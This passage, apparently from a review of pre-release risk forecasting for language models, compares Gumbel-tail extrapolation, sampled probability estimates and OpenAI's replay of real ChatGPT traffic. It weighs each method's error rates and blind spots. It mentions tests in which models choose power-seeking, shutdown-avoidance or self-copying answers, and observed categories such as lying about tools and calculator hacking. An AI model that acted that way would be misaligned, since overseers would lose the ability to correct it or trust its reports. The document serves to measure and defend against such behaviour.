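Jones and colleagues tested the forecast on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers split these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment, then compared the forecast with the highest probability in each larger set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal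 curve to $-\log p$ for all the evaluation prompts instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

| Worst-query risk | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

A mean error of 1.7 powers of ten corresponds to a factor of about 50, and 2.4 to a factor of about 250. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that share and the mean error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. So the typical forecast was useful, but some were nearly worthless, and an auditor with one evaluation set can't tell which kind a forecast is.

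Increasing the evaluation from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the Gumbel method's mean error by 0.68 and the log-normal's by 0.08. The log-normal probably improved less because most of the extra prompts are ordinary ones that provide little information about the tail. For behaviour frequency, the Gumbel method's mean error with 1,000 prompts was 0.76, compared with 4.04 for the log-normal. The Gumbel method's advantage was smaller for aggregate risk over as many as 500,000 prompts, where the errors were 1.3 and 2.5.

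In most of these tests, the researchers used the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information instead of measuring how often the model gave harmful answers. This probability takes only a single pass to calculate. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a key word within that sentence. Scoring a fixed sentence doesn't count the same information in other words, so it can make a prompt look much safer than it is. It may also rank prompts wrongly if some tend to produce a different wording.

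A smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku used 100 sampled answers, and sometimes 500, to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts of worst-query risk had a mean error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest rate in the evaluation as the forecast gave a mean error of 0.47, or a factor of about three. This is encouraging, but 100 answers can't measure probabilities far below 1%, and the highest of many noisy estimates is inflated. If every prompt had a true rate of 1%, the highest of 10,000 such estimates would still be about 6% or 7% by chance.

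Another test used multiple-choice questions instead of a fixed sentence, which made the probability of the bad answer easy to calculate. The bad answers had the model seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, and the test used 100,000 different system prompts. Worst-query forecasts had a mean error of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal. The errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28, respectively, when no system prompt in the evaluation had pushed the probability of the bad answer above 50%, which is when a developer would most want a forecast. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it acts freely.

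### Replacing the fixed sentence with estimated probabilities

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with the estimated probability of any harmful answer, which they obtained by sampling from a steered model and correcting the count. They applied this to the rewordings described earlier, 25 for each of 309 harmful requests, or 7,725 prompts in all. A random 30% served as the evaluation and the other 70% as the deployment. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation prompts with a probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that $n$ new prompts include one above $\tau$ is

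$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

Angell and colleagues report that this formula predicted the deployment set reliably at several thresholds.

The test is easier than it looks because nearly every request has rewordings in both parts. It shows that some wordings of a request help to predict others, but not that the method works for new requests. Keeping all wordings of a request in the same part would test that. Both parts also rely on the same kind of probability estimate, so if the steered model rarely or never produces some form of harmful answer, the estimates for the two parts can agree and both be too low.

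The formula does not extrapolate along a Gumbel line either. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation prompts exceeds a threshold, it gives a risk of zero for any number of new prompts. By the rule of three, up to 0.13% of prompts could still exceed the threshold. At that rate, 1,000 new prompts would have a 73% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimate probabilities better, while the Gumbel line extrapolates further, so the two approaches would complement each other.

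*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests that its estimates could also be used in the Gumbel forecast. The method would have to change first, because the forecast needs a separate probability for each prompt, while the paper's experiments measure the share of random prompts that lead to a given token.

### Forecasts compared with real traffic

A simulated deployment is only as realistic as its prompts. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations, with a new model writing the next reply. They used the share of replies that a judge flagged as their forecast for the new model. After release, they applied the same judge to about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026. The table shows some of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

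| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

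OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, with the largest errors roughly ten times as big. The simulation predicted almost exactly a tripling in the rate of lying about tools, but some other forecasts were worse than assuming no change.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a baseline that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. In the main statistical test, the simulation did not beat this baseline. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 that had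 changed less. Simulation therefore seems most useful for detecting large changes.

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone looked at the results. The later forecasts are still a fair blind test, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the earlier set, which did not significantly beat either the simple baseline or forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts.

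Sampling still can't reliably measure very rare behaviour. At the forecast rate of 1.3 per 100,000, extremism would appear in only two or three of 200,000 replies. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The team also looked for kinds of misbehaviour it had not been tracking, and found none in GPT-5.4's real traffic. It concluded that no new kind occurred more often than about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the automatic audit always catches a kind with at least ten examples in the sample, which is a strong assumption with thin evidence. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was the only new kind in the period studied, and the agents in AuditBench often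 missed behaviours.

### What breaks a projection

Every method above assumes that future prompts will resemble the ones in the evaluation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* draws its prompts from an artificial distribution and found that its estimates varied substantially with the choice of distribution. It therefore presents the estimates as controlled comparisons, not as rates in actual use. Real traffic also changes over time, and Williams and colleagues found that a single model's rates often varied more from week to week than rates changed from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest using only the most recent conversations. Public logs resemble current use less closely, and OpenAI points out that people who volunteer to share their chats may use a chatbot for less sensitive things than other users do.

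Some users also adapt to the model's responses. The formula for aggregate risk counts one response per prompt, but a person who gets a refusal may try again or reword the request. If someone posts a prompt online that has a 0.002 probability of producing the target output, and 1,000 people send it once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. Jones and colleagues leave out such adaptive behaviour and draw their prompts independently, so their forecasts could be far too low for determined attackers.

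An evaluation of long agent runs can count failures per action or per run. If each action has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong, a run of 300 actions fails about 0.3% of the time. Real actions aren't independent, because one mistake can lead to the next. A series of individually permitted actions can also add up to something harmful. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures. It now recommends that tests match real runs in both length and content.

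Replaying such runs is difficult because the model's actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools, working from about 120,000 runs by coding agents inside OpenAI. When the simulator had access to the original run, the code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic this way, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic, but forecasting a new model's behaviour in long runs is a harder test.

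A projection made for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The observed rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, then fell to about 18 with GPT-5.2. An auditor therefore has to measure the elicitation probabilities again for each version, even if the prompts stay the same.

The scarcity of extreme prompts is the hardest problem to solve before release. The longest extrapolation Jones and colleagues tested for worst-query risk was from 100 prompts to 90,000, a factor of 900. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million. The worked example shows that a small error in the slope can cause a large error in the forecast, although Jones and colleagues describe the additional distance as slight on a logarithmic plot. In a separate experiment, their forecasts tended to be too high, especially over longer extrapolations.

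They suggest refitting the line as real traffic comes in, which shortens the extrapolation and accounts for changes in what users send. This could warn a developer that a failure is becoming likely. It helps less with failures so serious that one case would be too many, because the model is already in use by the time the extra data arrive.
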